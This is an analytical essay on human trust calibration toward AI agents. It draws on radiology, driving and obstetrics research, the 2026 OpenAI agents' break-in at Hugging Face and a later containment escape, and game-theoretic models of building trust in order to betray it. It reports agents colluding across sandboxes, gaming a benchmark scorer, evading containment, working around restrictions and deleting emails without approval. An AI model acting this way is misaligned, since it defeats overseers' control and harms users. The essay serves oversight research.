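The rare-target effect is the tendency to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published a laboratory study of it in 2005, when radiologists were already worried about it, and it has since been found in several kinds of real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, than in the session, where half the images showed it.

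The effect can be large when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. Users presumably wanted most of those, such as emails to customers, so the harmful ones must be rarer still.

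The explanations overlap. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in most of the analyses, though the researchers think rarity probably also has some direct effect. A long run of harmless commands is dull, so a user's mind may wander, whether because the task is repetitive or because there is nothing to find.

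A better experiment on coding agents would vary how the prompts look while keeping the rate of dangerous commands fixed, and then do the reverse. If habituation is the main cause of missed commands, changing how the prompts look should help people catch more of them. If rarity is the main cause, people should catch a larger share when dangerous commands are more common, which is also the idea behind training people with planted errors.

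The distinction matters for the programmer who turned approvals back on after her agent deleted a folder. If she had been lax because the agent had earned her trust, the failure gives her a reason to read the prompts again. If she had been lax out of habituation, she may read carefully for an hour and then click through as before. In that case, her settings would suggest a large and lasting reaction even though her oversight had barely changed.

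Dangerous commands are more common among the actions that automated review blocks than among all the actions an agent attempts. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, it would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of 10,000. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find that about one in six was dangerous. But auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent, so the user sees few of them, and nobody would review the two dangerous actions that get through.

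### Operators and drivers who stop watching

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found a similar decline among people operating simulated aircraft systems. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at noticing automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases. Someone who does other work while supervising a coding agent that almost never fails faces both of the conditions that made people miss the most failures.

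*Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996) is closer to Anthropic's experiment, because the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, except that people with a single complex task did equally well in both. These operators had to notice the problem on their own, whereas Claude Code's prompts stop the work and show the user the command. The testers still missed most of the dangerous commands. Making people look is evidently not enough to make them catch an error, as with the students in Berlin who opened all the data on a wrong diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

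Road studies cover longer periods. Between 2016 and 2019, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent 29 drivers around Boston Volvos with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Pilot Assist controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The researchers used video to measure the share of time drivers spent handling phones, controls, food or other objects on major highways.

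| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. In the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group A also began to take both hands off the wheel. The odds of this were 9.6 times as high as in the first two weeks with Pilot Assist, and 17 times as high as when they drove by hand in the same period. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally gave lower figures for group A, but the institute corrected them after finding errors in how its analysts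 had coded the video.

These increases are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour on the roads the researchers analysed, and group B used it for 36 minutes. The rise in overall distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. Drivers who disliked the system may also have stopped using it, in which case the later figures would mostly describe those who trusted it.

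Group C used Pilot Assist far more than the other groups and was distracted from the start, which a slow build-up of trust can't explain. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before the participants tried it. The other groups had heard more about its limits. But group C also had newer software and drove more on highways, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered. A user who has heard colleagues praise an agent might similarly relax before she has her own record of how it performs.

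Drivers' attention faded even though they didn't have to approve each turn of the wheel, so getting used to approval prompts can't be the reason. Removing the prompts from a coding agent therefore wouldn't guarantee that its users keep watching.

### Whether one success causes a jump

Anthropic's February figures do not show users as a whole suddenly handing over much more autonomy after a single impressive success, which would be the counterpart of the programmer's reaction to one failure. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time that Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 among the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile. The rise was smooth across the release of new models. If people had let the agent run longer simply because each new model was more capable, the time should have jumped sharply at the releases.

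That smooth curve describes only the longest turns, about one in a thousand. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed. Turn length also depends on the difficulty of the task and the speed of the model, as well as on trust. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

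A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes by individuals. If 1,000 users each turned approvals off for good after one spectacular success, and those successes were spread evenly over 100 days, the share of users without approvals would rise by one percentage point a day, even though each user had changed abruptly. The figures are evidence against a sudden change by many users at once, for example when a new model comes out, but they don't show how each person reacts to a notable success by their own agent. To learn that, researchers would need to compare what users do with their settings in the hours after a notable success with what they do after an ordinary one.

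A case from February 2026 shows how a run of successes can mislead even an expert. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email. According to TechBriefly (2026), it worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted more than 200 emails without it.

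Yue described the incident on X and posted screenshots of her attempts to stop the agent. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake". She explained that the real inbox was too large. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when an agent runs out of room for its working text, it compresses the earlier part. The instruction to wait may have been lost that way. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

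Her trust came from weeks of results rather than a single success, but those results came from an easier task. If the fault appears only when an inbox exceeds a certain size, a thousand clean runs on a small inbox give no evidence about it.

Yue also hadn't meant to give up approval. She asked the agent to wait for her, but it could already delete email, so her only safeguard was an instruction that the agent could lose or ignore. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program itself holds a command back until the user answers. When Yue's instruction failed, she tried to interrupt the agent from her phone, but it kept deleting email until she ran to the computer hosting it. Experienced users who replace approvals with interruptions depend, as Yue did, on noticing problems in time and having a stop command that works.

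## Doctors and companies after one bad outcome

A programmer who turns approvals back on after one failure can usually defend the decision, because she learned something from the failure about an agent she will use again tomorrow. Over-correction is easier to measure when each case is unrelated to the last. Doctors face such cases every day, since each patient is a different person, and hospitals record what doctors did before and after something went wrong.

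### Switching delivery method after a complication

A 2021 study in *Science* by the health economist Manasvini Singh covered more than 86,000 births, delivered by 231 physicians at two academic hospitals over 21 years. She describes the results in *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, an article in The Conversation. When a delivery had complications, the doctor was more likely to use the other method with the next patient. The increase was up to 3.6% for caesareans after a complicated vaginal delivery, and up to 3.4% for vaginal deliveries after a complicated caesarean. Singh estimates that this led to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year at each hospital. Each hospital averaged roughly 2,000 births a year, so her estimate amounts to between three and four births in every hundred.

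Most decisions would therefore have been the same without the bad outcome. People in the forecasting experiments reacted far more strongly, but they had little besides their own impressions to guide them, whereas a patient's condition often determines how she should give birth.

Singh calls this an over-correction because the effect should be zero. The counting rule gives nearly the same answer. If a doctor has attended 500 vaginal deliveries and 50 had complications, one more complication raises her estimate of the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to justify operating on a different patient.

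In *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on Singh's study, Li and Colby (2021) report that the effect held in 2,560 versions of the statistical model. It also remained after Singh accounted for tiredness, workload, planned caesareans and similarities between consecutive patients. Switching after a complication slightly raised the chance that the next mother or baby died. More experienced doctors switched more often.

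This was a very short recency effect. Complications in the doctor's last delivery mattered only if it had happened within the previous 72 hours, and complications two, three or four patients earlier made no difference. The experiments on the order of errors did not show whether the effect of a failure fades without new evidence. These births suggest that it can, because the doctors had attended no other delivery in between.

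Psychologists call the underlying rule "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating what worked and switching after a loss. Li and Colby point out that it makes sense when the next case closely resembles the last one. So it can suit a programmer who gives the same agent another similar task, even though it works badly for an obstetrician.

### Warfarin after a bleed and after a stroke

Warfarin prevents blood clots, so doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. It can also cause serious bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) used Ontario health records to study how doctors reacted to each kind of harm. The main analysis covered 530 physicians whose patient had a serious bleed while taking warfarin and 704 whose patient had a stroke while not taking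 it.

For each physician, the researchers compared two other patients with atrial fibrillation: the last to leave hospital in the 90 days before the event, and the first from a period after it. The table gives the change in the odds of receiving warfarin, meaning the chance of receiving it divided by the chance of not receiving it.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
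|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | −21% | −5% |
| 91–180 | −40% | +5% |
| 181–270 | −39% | +22% |
| 271–360 | −28% | +23% |

About 48% of patients received warfarin before the bleed, so a 40% fall in the odds means about 12 fewer prescriptions per 100 patients. None of the changes after a stroke was statistically significant. Prescriptions of ACE inhibitors, another common type of heart drug, did not change significantly after either event, so the doctors had not become wary of drugs in general.

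The fall looks like an over-correction by medical standards. About 92% of these patients were at high risk of stroke under the guidelines Choudhry and colleagues used, yet fewer than half received warfarin even before the bleed. Clinical trials had already shown that the drug prevents strokes, and one patient's bleed adds almost nothing to that evidence.

The contrast between bleeds and strokes is less certain, because the study could easily have missed a modest rise in prescribing after a stroke. But for the first nine months, it can rule out a reaction as strong as the one to bleeds. It would take a 67% rise in the odds to offset a 40% fall, and the stroke data for the same period are compatible with a rise of 34% at most.

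Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations. Dramatic bleeds come to mind easily, which makes them seem more likely, and doctors may regret harm from prescribing a drug more than harm from withholding one. People who supervise AI agents face a similar imbalance. A programmer whose agent deletes a folder knows that she gave it permission, but if she finishes a security fix a week late because she reviewed every command, she may never blame her caution.

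Doctors' reaction to a bleed lasted most of a year, whereas the obstetricians' reaction lasted less than three days. A bleed that puts a patient in hospital may be harder to forget than most complications of childbirth. Doctors who prescribe less warfarin also see fewer patients do well on it, much as a user who abandons an AI agent after an early failure never sees it succeed. Prescribing may have fallen less in the first 90 days only because some doctors had not yet heard about the bleed.

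Emergency doctors reacted more briefly, and perhaps more usefully, after diagnosing a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) found that their rate of testing later patients for it was 1.4 percentage points higher over the next ten days, an increase of about 15%. There was no significant change over the following 50 days. The study covered 7,400 physicians and 417,000 patients with shortness of breath, according to UCLA Health.

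Singh says that doctors who order more tests after missing a diagnosis may have been testing too little before, so it is hard to call the change an over-correction. Similarly, an AI company that adds monitoring after an incident may have had too little before.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark, in sandboxes meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then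 worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Whether a large reaction was justified depends partly on whether the incident revealed a fault that OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, so an attempt to break out was foreseeable. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes would organize an attack on another company. Even one incident of that kind can justify a large change.

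OpenAI's first response looks too weak in hindsight. The agents had been using an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. The week that METR examined began two days later, so the initial response evidently did not stop the agents.

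A company can match its response to a fault only if it knows what the fault was, and early explanations may be wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account, in which the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. In METR's later reconstruction, they were trying to understand how the scorer worked. Locking the solutions away would address the first goal but not the second. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so some of the evidence was unreliable.

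### Two pauses and the rules that followed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company next stopped all work in which its most advanced models in research clusters could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the projects one at a time to decide which could resume.

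In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company said it was slowing down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules. Since the second reason concerned what a future model could do, the August measures don't show how strongly OpenAI would have reacted to the break-in alone.

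A second escape followed on 20 September. A model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff had to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

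OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The escape seems to have done little harm, so the company was reacting to more than the damage. It had learned that its new barriers had a hole and that its emergency stop did not work, and both flaws would have been the same if the agent had done something much worse.

Both pauses ended, but OpenAI kept many of the new restrictions. It set them out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. The table compares the main weaknesses with the changes that addressed them.

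| Weakness | Lasting change |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages and reached the internet through a shared service | The most advanced models train offline, in sandboxes and virtual machines, behind a barrier around the whole cluster |
| Monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools | Monitoring covers everything these models generate in research and in use by staff |
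| A gap in DNS filtering let an agent contact a chatbot | Two independent layers now block such contact |
| The automatic shutdown failed | A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds |

These changes closely match the faults. The new stop control, for example, works on the machines that run the model, so it doesn't depend on whether each researcher's program includes a way to stop. Other rules are more general. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, even if that run has never had an incident.

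Deliberate testing is better evidence than the second escape of whether the August measures were too weak, because judging them by one later failure would repeat the mistake of over-weighting the latest result. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. The company therefore had several known weaknesses to fix, regardless of how it felt about the September incident.

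OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI was also under outside scrutiny. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the July break-in had already prompted a Senate investigation, according to TechSpot. A company in that position may restrict its models partly to reassure the public.

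### Reactions at Anthropic and the banks

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These included evaluations that had caused no trouble, though they too had the internet access that made the actions possible. An earlier warning came in September, when TechSpot reported that Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

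Some American banks tightened control of their own agents because of what had happened at OpenAI, according to unnamed banking and industry sources cited in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Several banks set up internal teams to examine their systems after the break-in. Banks are now separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials, limiting how long they can work, and making backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down.

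The break-in was a vivid event outside the banks' own record, and doctors may react to such events too. Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) recalls that rates of vaginal birth after a previous caesarean rose gradually when hospitals encouraged it. The rates then plummeted after an obstetrician had a patient whose uterus ruptured, or even heard of such a case. This recollection includes no figures, but it describes doctors reacting strongly to news about somebody else's patient.

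The banks had better reason to react than a doctor who hears of a uterine rupture, because many of them may not have known that agents could cooperate across sandboxes, while obstetricians already knew that a uterus can rupture. But the incident is only partly relevant to the banks' own agents. OpenAI's agents were skilled at hacking and had reduced safeguards, and a bank's agent that sorts loan applications may have neither the skill nor any reason to break out.

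Most of the banks' measures suit this uncertainty, because restricting an agent's credentials limits the damage from many kinds of failure and need not stop the agent from doing its job. One source told Reuters that the incident also discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. That reaction is less precise, because a bank that puts off a more reliable model and keeps an older one with the same broad access may end up with more risk.

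### Fewer approvals in the same year

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey published in October in which 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their organizations let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organizations would let an agent change a production environment, the live systems that customers depend on, or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. These results suggest that organizations don't mainly react to the latest news, since a year of publicized failures would then be expected to make them more restrictive.

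Three in four of these organizations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter had an agent start an action that nobody had approved. At least 45% of the organizations must have both relaxed approvals and had an issue or warning sign, since that is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

This counts against the idea that any failure leads an organization to take back control. But the survey doesn't give the order of events, so some organizations may have relaxed approvals, had an incident and then partly tightened them again. Many of the issues may have been minor. Agents also improved during the year, which could justify giving them more autonomy despite some failures. A better test would follow the same organizations month by month and compare the permissions they gave agents just before and after an incident.

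In the same article, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says the trend arises because organizations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. His company has an interest in selling security controls, but the survey fits his account. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do, the least popular answer. And 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

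An organization can also restrict its agents in one way while giving them more freedom in another. OpenAI cut its training runs off from the internet, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI staff use unreleased models that can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must by default let an automated reviewer check risky actions, and Claude Code made automated review its default in the same months. An agent's actions can therefore be checked just as often with fewer human approvals, though the people who used to give those approvals have less say in what the agent does.

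### Why the failure rate matters

Singh could call the obstetricians' reaction an over-correction because the last patient's complication is almost no evidence about the next patient. Reactions to the AI incidents can't be judged the same way, because an escape is some evidence about the next run of a similar model. How much evidence depends on how often such models escape, which outsiders don't know.

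Suppose a company has one serious escape in its first year of running a new kind of agent. With a standard 95% margin of error, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one escape in 40 years to more than five a year. Suppose also that an escape does $1 billion of harm, and that a $100 million pause leads to fixes that halve the number of escapes in the following year. The pause is then worthwhile if the company would otherwise expect more than one escape every five years. One incident can't show whether the rate is that high, so the pause could be an over-correction or well worth the money.

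It isn't obvious how to count the failures either. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so they did not act independently. If a company that has run a million agents counts such an attack as one failure, the counting rule with a uniform prior gives an estimated failure rate of 2 in a million. If the company counts each of the 700 agents as a failure, the estimate is about 700 in a million.

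The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Before the break-in, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which its models used tools. In September it disclosed six more incidents and was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). If a company goes from monitoring a fifth of its runs to monitoring all of them, it will find about five times as many incidents even if its agents behave the same. A board that reacts to the number of reports would then restrict the agents because oversight had improved.

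Many organizations that use agents could not work out how often their own agents fail. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The others may learn of a failure only when it causes visible damage, so their records will leave out many of the less visible failures.

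The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. To calculate a failure rate from these logs, companies would also have to count the monitored runs in which they found no problem, separately for each model and each level of access.

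## Failures timed by an adversary

Even a carefully counted failure rate predicts future failures only if the system fails by accident. If somebody chooses when the system fails, its record shows what that person wanted users to see. That person could be an outsider who tampers with the system or someone at the company that sells it. An AI agent with its own goals could in principle also choose when to fail.

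An adversary who controls an AI system's failures, such as a rival of the company that makes it, may want people to abandon the system even though it is good. This requires failures that users notice. An adversary may instead want to betray users when a lot is at stake, which requires a clean record until then. Swindlers use the same method when they repay several small loans and then disappear with a large one.

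### Making people give up a good system

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how an adversary could make people rely less on an accurate AI. They had 225 American online workers identify birds in photographs, choosing from nine kinds such as sparrow and gull. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was normally right 96% of the time, but the researchers made it fail on 5 of the first 16 photographs.

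For some participants, the researchers picked the five photographs at random. For others, they picked photographs where people tend to feel sure of their own answer. Everyone then identified the same ten additional birds, and the AI was right about all of them.

People agreed with the AI less often on these ten birds if they had seen it fail on tasks where they felt sure than if they had seen it fail at random (p = 0.031). The first group also trusted it less at the end, though the evidence for that is marginal (p = 0.07). Lu and colleagues call this an effect of timing, but they varied which tasks the AI failed on, not whether it failed early or late. In some experiments, accidental errors lowered people's final ratings more when they came late, so an adversary might also prefer to fail just before users review a system, though Lu and colleagues didn't test that.

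The effect was small. The choice of tasks explained about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, and people sometimes agreed only because they already had the right answer. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, which was how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Every group saw five failures, so the experiment can't show how much the failures reduced reliance in total.

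Participants could have reacted this way without being biased, because they apparently never learned the right answers and so could recognise an error only if they knew the bird. Suppose a user notices failures only on the half of the tasks where she feels sure, and counts everything else as a success. If all five failures fall on those tasks, she estimates a success rate of 12/18, or 67%, using the counting rule with a uniform prior. If the failures fall at random, she will typically notice two or three and estimate about 80%.

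This may also explain why Anthis and colleagues found no clear difference in what people would pay for a diagram tool that failed on easy tasks and one that failed on hard tasks. Their participants could see every failure. If visibility matters more than difficulty, an adversary who wants people to abandon a system only has to make it fail where they will notice.

The adversary can then stop, because the users' own caution continues the harm. Participants in Lu and colleagues' study turned down advice even after the AI had stopped making mistakes. The harm could be greater with a system that protects people. If an adversary can make an automated reviewer block harmless commands, users may switch the reviewer off, which will let dangerous commands through.

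Few researchers have studied attacks of this kind. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers about attacks on AI models and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with the people who use them. They also simulated attacks at different moments in a series of decisions and found that more frequent attacks were not always more effective. They argue that users who see a system fail repeatedly stop relying on it, so its wrong answers no longer affect their decisions. This loss of reliance limits an attacker who wants to mislead users but helps one who wants them to abandon the system.

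### What a betrayal costs

Economists have studied the other aim, earning trust in order to betray it, since at least the 1980s. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses the decision to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show that someone is reliable, so people build credibility by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful help. This can sustain a long relationship without a contract, but at some point a person may gain more by betraying the trust than by keeping it.

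A simple inequality shows when. Suppose an adversary gains v from every task that a user hands over without checking. A betrayal brings a single gain G, but the user then checks everything for the next k tasks, so the adversary loses k × v. Betrayal pays when

G > k × v

The three imaginary users from the start count a failure differently, so they impose very different values of k. Each has seen 99 successes, and each leaves approvals off only while she estimates the agent's success rate at 95% or higher. She keeps counting successes while approvals are on. The table assumes that each unchecked task is worth $10 to the adversary.

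| User | Estimate after one betrayal | Tasks with approvals on (k) | Betrayal pays if it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every result equally | 0.980 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Gives the latest result a weight of 0.2 | 0.792 | 7 | More than $70 |
| Counts one failure as 25 | 0.794 | 394 | More than $3,940 |

The recency-weighted user forgets quickly, so an agent loses little by betraying her. The user who counts every result equally is even easier to exploit, although her method works best when failures are accidental and happen at a fixed rate. Her estimate of the agent's success rate would stay above 95% after four betrayals in a row. In the long run, an agent could betray her on one task in 20 without losing its autonomy.

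An economic model from 2012 predicts this kind of behaviour. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that customers in the model assume a firm chooses between good and bad work with fixed odds, whatever has happened so far, so their opinion depends only on the number of good and bad jobs, not the order. A patient firm first builds a good enough record. It then cheats as often as it can without losing its customers, and returns to good work whenever one more bad job would drive them away.

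Long memories also have limits as a deterrent. If the relationship has a 5% chance of ending after each task, the adversary should value the next task at 0.95 × v, the one after at 0.95² × v, and so on, which adds up to only 19v for all future tasks. The adversary loses 5.7v if it goes untrusted for seven tasks and almost 19v if it goes untrusted for 394, so the longer punishment deters only about three times as much. If the adversary never needs the user's trust again, v is zero and a memory of any length fails to deter it.

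### When users see only the recent past

Even a user with a perfect memory may see only part of a system's record. A company may keep logs for only a month, or a new employee who takes over an agent may look at only its last few jobs.

*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a market like this, in which new customers see only how a seller behaved in the last few periods. Customers gradually trust an opportunistic seller more, even when they know it is opportunistic. They profit while its reputation grows, at the expense of less informed customers who come later. Similarly, an employee might keep using an agent she has doubts about because it works well for now, and leave her successor with a clean recent log and no warning.

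In a related model from Liu (2011), *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, customers can look further back but have to pay to do so. The opportunistic firm behaves well until its past misconduct is further back than any customer will check, then exploits the customers who trust it most.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which each customer sees only what the firm did last time. The firm's profit depends on its own work and on whether the customer trusts it enough to order a customised product.

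| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer is wary |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 2 | 0 |
| Bad work | 3 | 1 |

In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, a firm always earns one unit more today by doing bad work, but a trusting customer is worth two units more to it than a wary one. In the equilibrium they construct, a dishonest firm cheats every customer who has just seen good work. It then does good or bad work with equal probability until it has done one good job, and cheats again. Over time, only a third of its jobs are good. Customers still trust a firm whose last job was good because at least half of all firms in the example are honest, and honest firms always do good work.

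Gradual forgetting can have a similar effect to a short record. One chapter of *Essays on reputation and repeated games* models customers who sample a seller's past at random, with older periods less likely to come up. If that likelihood falls with age faster than a fairly lax threshold, the seller always does whatever pays best at the moment, even when that is cheating.

But longer records don't always protect customers. In a model by Pei (2024), customers see how many times a seller took each action in its last K periods. They can be sure of doing nearly as well as possible only if K is below a certain cutoff, because a longer record weakens their incentive to punish the seller. Similarly, the user who counted 99 successes equally had no reason to turn approvals back on after one betrayal.

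Cycles of building trust and then exploiting it are not inevitable either. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) treats trust as a public score that rises and falls by a fixed rule. When it approximates many small interactions as a continuous flow, no strategy gains from such cycles. This approximation smooths out single events, so the result may not apply to an agent that mostly handles routine work and then gets one task worth far more than the rest.

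### Telling the truth until the fifth round

People use this strategy without training in game theory, and it works on other people. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), pairs played 20 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, a sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a value between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the number, and learned whether the message had been true. Round five counted five times as much as any other.

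One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the more wrong the receiver was. They had to lie in about half of the rounds but could choose which ones. Receivers knew these proportions, but not whether they were dealing with a person or a computer.

About 27% of senders told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth. Receivers trusted them too much in that round, and these senders did better than those who lied at other times.

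Ettinger and Jehiel think most receivers assumed that a human sender was equally likely to lie in every round. Such a receiver starts with a 20% estimate that the sender is a computer. A computer is certain to send four true messages in a row, but a person who lies at random has only a 1 in 16 chance of doing so, so four true messages raise the estimate to 80%. The receiver then expects a true message in round five with a probability of 90%. That would be correct if people lied at random, but people who saved their first lie for round five were about as common as computers, so the chance of a lie after four true messages could be close to a half.

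The strategy was about as common when round five counted ten times as much, and when people could lie as often as they liked. Telling receivers that the human senders were working against them made little difference in the first two games, though behaviour changed somewhat with more practice. But when the game ended right after round five, only 5% of senders used the strategy. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may be less inclined to expect others to reason naively when the important round is also the last.

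They compare the game to a wartime deception. German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to keep sending Moscow accurate information, apparently in order to mislead Moscow at a key moment. The plan largely failed because the network's captured leader got a warning out. Moscow could check the messages against events, but it couldn't tell from their accuracy who was sending them.

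### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

In 2024 someone nearly broke into a very large number of computers by first doing more than two years of useful volunteer work on XZ Utils, a free compression program. Many versions of the Linux operating system include it, and its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a person using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first change on 29 October 2021, followed by more useful ones. By the end of 2022, Tan could add code directly to the project, and The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) explains that this no longer required anyone's approval. On 23 February 2024, Tan added a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take control of machines running the program.

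All three imaginary users would have trusted Tan by then, because Collin had seen no failure that they could overreact to or forget.

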